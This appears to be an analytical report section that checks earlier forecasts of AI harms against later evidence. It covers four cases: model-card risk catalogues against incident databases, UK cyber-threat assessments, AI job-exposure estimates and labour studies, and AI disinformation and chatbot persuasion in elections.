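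These audits suggest that AI developers should arrange monitoring when they make a forecast, since most of the British predictions could not be learned from once the project was finished. Forecast ranges may also need to extend further towards greater harm. Because a developer may replace a model within months, whereas a dam stays much the same for decades, a yearly forecast about AI has to follow the product as its models change and record which models people were using at the time.

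### Case 1: The kinds of harm experts expected

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers and researchers write about with real incidents. For the developers' views, they collected about 461,000 model cards in July 2024. Model cards are the documents that describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and in about 85% of those the developer had left the default text in place or added nothing of substance.

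The remaining cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, 2,863 of them distinct. To represent researchers' views, Rao and colleagues used 967 risks that the MIT AI Risk Repository had gathered from 43 published frameworks. They compared both sets of risks with 869 incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database by January 2025. The comparison used all 37,401 mentions, so a risk that many developers copied from one another counted many times.

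| Kind of harm | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is much stronger for developers than for researchers. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents, nearly four times the share of developers' mentions that covered malicious use of any kind. Developers sometimes described relevant risks too vaguely to act on. For example, one card for a video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", but not what someone might do with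 them.

For researchers, the gap on malicious use is only five percentage points, and part of it may come from the method. A language model sorted the incidents, while people had sorted the researchers' risks. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on the researchers' list, it wrongly put 32 of the 967 risks (about 3%) under malicious use. If it made this mistake as often with incidents, and seldom missed incidents that did involve malicious use, most of the gap would disappear. The 18-point gap for developers is far too large to explain this way.

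News coverage is a bigger problem, because incident databases miss many slow harms, such as a gradual decline in the quality of office jobs. Suppose journalists are five times less likely to report a socioeconomic or environmental harm than any other kind. Correcting for that would raise its share of incidents from 4% to 17%, almost exactly the share it has in the researchers' list:

(4 × 5)/(4 × 5 + 96) = 17%

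The researchers may therefore have been right about these harms. Rao and colleagues also regard the researchers' emphasis on them as forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear. The same calculation would explain the developers' figure only if journalists were about seven times as likely to report malicious use as other harms. That is possible but a lot to assume, especially since fraud, a form of malicious use, is heavily underreported.

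The model cards were not forecasts in the strict sense, because the people writing them were not estimating how often each harm would occur. Someone who shares a small program for classifying photographs of birds also has little reason to write about fraud. Some of the incidents happened years before the cards were written. A proper test would use lists from a single date and only incidents that happened later. Even then, a share of incidents would not measure severity, and one serious attack on a hospital could matter more than a hundred offensive chatbot replies.

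The newer *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) does separate earlier data from later data. It describes software that recommends past incidents for the designers of a new product to learn from. An AI judge chose its recommendations over those of a simpler system in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% when the products came from the following 20 months. This shows that the recommendations stayed relevant by the judge's assessment, but not that the new products went on to cause similar harm.

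Rao and colleagues' comparison is reasonable evidence that developers should write more about misuse, but the data are too weak to show that researchers have their priorities wrong.

### Case 2: Cyberattacks in the United Kingdom

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses standard probability terms in its forecasts. "Almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" means about 80% to 90%, and "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%.

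NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It predicted that less skilled attackers would gain the most, particularly in deceiving people into giving up passwords. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, predicted more frequent and intense threats, mostly from improvements to existing methods.

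Evidence from November 2026 covers some of the same subjects. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the agency had seen this rise since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software built for testing an organisation's defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

| Forecast | Evidence so far | Verdict |
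|---|---|---|
| January 2024: AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Serious incidents rose, but no published count shows how many were due to AI | Plausible, but AI's contribution is unproven |
| May 2025: growth will come from existing methods, not new kinds of attack | In November 2026, attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses | Supported so far |
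| May 2025: most attackers will use or adapt commercial and open models | Attackers used open models and resold access | Supported so far |
| May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely up to 2027 | The new tools are fast and persistent, but add no new capability | Still open |

The rise since September 2026 falls within the period of the second forecast but came too late to confirm the first, which covered the two years to January 2026. The agency's annual reviews provide better evidence on the first forecast. They counted 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, while the total number of incidents the agency handled barely changed, from 430 to 429. The incidents it handled became more serious, but the published totals don't show what part AI played.

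The 2024 forecast was also hard to prove wrong. NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had used AI effectively. By that reasoning, any rise confirms that AI was responsible, even if the real cause was a new criminal gang or a war. The assessment also expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the threat, so a fall in attacks would not have clearly counted against the forecast either.

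The agency has also been judging its own forecasts. In its annual review, NCSC (2024) said that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. The agency has access to classified intelligence, so it may well be right, but readers had no figures to check the claim against.

Two reports from November 2026 also seem to conflict, but both can be true. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published on 3 November, reported that software companies were finding far more flaws with AI, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploiting correspondingly more flaws. Three weeks later, the agency announced the marked rise. The first report compares attacks with the large number of newly found flaws, while the second is about AI tools that mostly exploit old weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key. The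 agency's annual review also covered only the year to 31 August, as NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) shows. The agency has not published a count, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise was.

News reports can give conflicting versions of the same published count. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*, which reports a speech by the head of the NCSC, gives just over 200 incidents in the 12 months to May 2026, about 75% of them (roughly 150) linked to hostile states. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* attributes all 200 to hostile states and places them in the first five months of 2026, a rate of 480 a year. An assessor who used one article for a baseline and the other for an update could wrongly conclude that state-linked attacks had roughly tripled. Neither article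 counts attacks that used AI separately.

The agency could get better data by counting the attacks each month that bear traces of the new frameworks and estimating how many succeeded. This is practical because, according to Martin, the frameworks are "noisy", or easy to detect. If attackers switched to quieter tools, the count would fall without any reduction in attacks, making it less useful. The agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

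The forecast about fully automated attacks can't be settled yet. It is unclear whether "to 2027" includes all of that year, and someone would have to decide which attacks count as "advanced". NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* also noted the arrival of more capable models in December 2026. If an automated attack of this kind happens in 2027, that alone will not show that a forecast of about 30% was wrong.

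A more recent forecast will be easier to check because it has a definite event and a date. Martin reports that the agency considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Investigators will still need to agree on what makes malware "AI-powered".

The agency correctly described how attackers would use AI, at least up to the end of 2026. Its main claim, that AI would make attacks more numerous and more harmful, is probably true, but no one has measured this effect.

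### Case 3: Employment

Labour economists use "exposure" in a different sense from the one used so far. They call a job exposed to AI if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. Exposure therefore measures what is technically possible, and gives little indication of how many employers will use AI for those tasks.

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known early estimate, put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation and said this might happen over "a decade or two". Ten years later, US unemployment was below 4%. That doesn't strictly refute the estimate, because the second decade runs until 2033 and people whose jobs disappear often find others. It does show that the 47% figure was of little use to governments in predicting job losses by any particular year.

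Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) made a more careful estimate in *GPTs are GPTs*. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time needed to do it without reducing quality. By this measure, about 80% of US workers had jobs in which at least 10% of the tasks were exposed, and about 19% had jobs in which at least half were. They said they were not predicting when employers would adopt the technology, or whether it would replace workers or help them.

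An exposure measure can still be tested as a ranking. If it is useful, employment should weaken first in the jobs it ranks highest, after allowing for other causes. Several studies have looked for this:

| Study | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) | US payroll records from the company ADP | A 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs |
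| Humlum and Vestergaard, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) | Danish surveys of 25,000 workers, linked to official records | No significant effect on earnings or hours; average effects above 1% ruled out |
| Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025) | US household survey | No discernible disruption to the mix of occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release |
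| Massenkoff and McCrory, *Labor market impacts of AI* (Anthropic, March 2026) | US household survey and records of how people use Claude | No systematic rise in unemployment in exposed jobs; tentative signs of slower hiring of young people |

These studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest, because they covered different groups of workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs made up 1% of all employees (an invented figure), a 13% fall in their number would reduce total employment by only 0.13%. That would be a serious loss for those workers, but national employment figures vary by more than this for many reasons. The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, so it would show little effect if employers kept their existing staff but stopped hiring graduates.

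Household surveys also reach few people in any one occupation, which limits research like Crane and Soto's study of programmers. If a survey reaches 1,000 programmers a month, random variation can easily make the estimated number of programmers rise or fall by 5% from one month to the next. Averaging over a year helps, but other influences on employment may have changed by then. Payroll records such as ADP's cover far more people, although ADP's customers are not a random sample of US employers.

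The hardest step is estimating what would have happened without AI. US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back, so young programmers might have struggled to find work even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers who were more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, and found a similar pattern after leaving out technology companies. These results make interest rates and overhiring less convincing as a full explanation, but they don't rule out a cause that affected young people in exposed jobs throughout the economy, such as a growing number of graduates competing for office work.

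The early exposure measures seem to have identified some of the right occupations, but they did not predict when effects would appear, how large they would be, or that the first signs would be among young workers. The studies up to early 2026 are evidence against any forecast of large, general job losses by then. They are much weaker evidence about what happens once employers have had more time to adapt to models that can work alone for hours.

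### Case 4: Elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2024*, for which it had surveyed roughly 1,500 experts. They ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the following two years. About half the world's population lived in countries holding national elections that year, and the report warned that AI was making false content easier to produce and that such content could undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments.

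Days after the report came out, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. But later studies found fewer important cases than many people had feared. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at Britain's Alan Turing Institute (2024) identified 16 AI fakes that spread widely during the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed a result.

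*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined cases that the magazine *Wired* had collected around the world. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. For example, some politicians used AI to translate their own speeches. In many of the deceptive cases, the makers could have produced something similar cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during major elections in 2024.

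These counts of content have the same weaknesses as incident databases. Fact-checkers rarely see private messages, and they may not recognise a good fake. More importantly, counting fakes doesn't measure their effect on votes. To find out whether a fake changed a result, a researcher would need to know who saw it and compare how they voted with how similar people who didn't see it voted. Hardly anybody collected such data, which is partly why there is "no evidence of an effect".

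The warnings may also have prevented some harm. In February 2024, US regulators confirmed that using AI-generated voices in automated calls without consent was illegal, and 20 technology companies promised to work against deceptive election content. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the election. Records like this help test whether harm was prevented, but this one is not enough, because many of the requests were probably jokes and anyone determined to make a fake could have used an open model instead.

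The evidence counts against the prediction that fakes would decide major elections in 2024. It is much less informative about conversations with chatbots, which most of the warnings did not concern. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to an AI model that argued for one of the candidates before the 2024 election. People leaning towards Donald Trump who talked to a model supporting Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. However, the participants had agreed to take part, and a shift on the scale does not necessarily mean a changed vote.

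This matters for the US midterm elections of November 2026 because Mengesha and colleagues' estimates imply that the number of weekly US chatbot users grew about sevenfold during 2024 and 2025. Even if chatbots had no measurable effect on voting in 2024, it would be a mistake to assume the same for an electorate that uses them much more.

The effect researchers would be looking for may be small. In a hypothetical congressional district with 300,000 voters, if 1% had a long political conversation with a chatbot that favoured one candidate, and 3% of those people switched to that candidate from the opponent, 90 votes would change and the margin would shift by 180. That could decide a very close race but would be undetectable in almost any other. If other chatbots favoured the opponent, part of the effect would cancel out.

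Counting deepfakes from the midterms would therefore not answer the most important question, which is what effect AI had on voters. Researchers would do better to combine surveys of how voters used chatbots with tests of what the chatbots told them, and then compare similar voters who did and did not ask for political advice. Official records of who voted usually take months to complete, and they never show which candidate a person chose. An assessment published within weeks of the 2026 vote can therefore describe what AI systems produced but can establish little about their effects.
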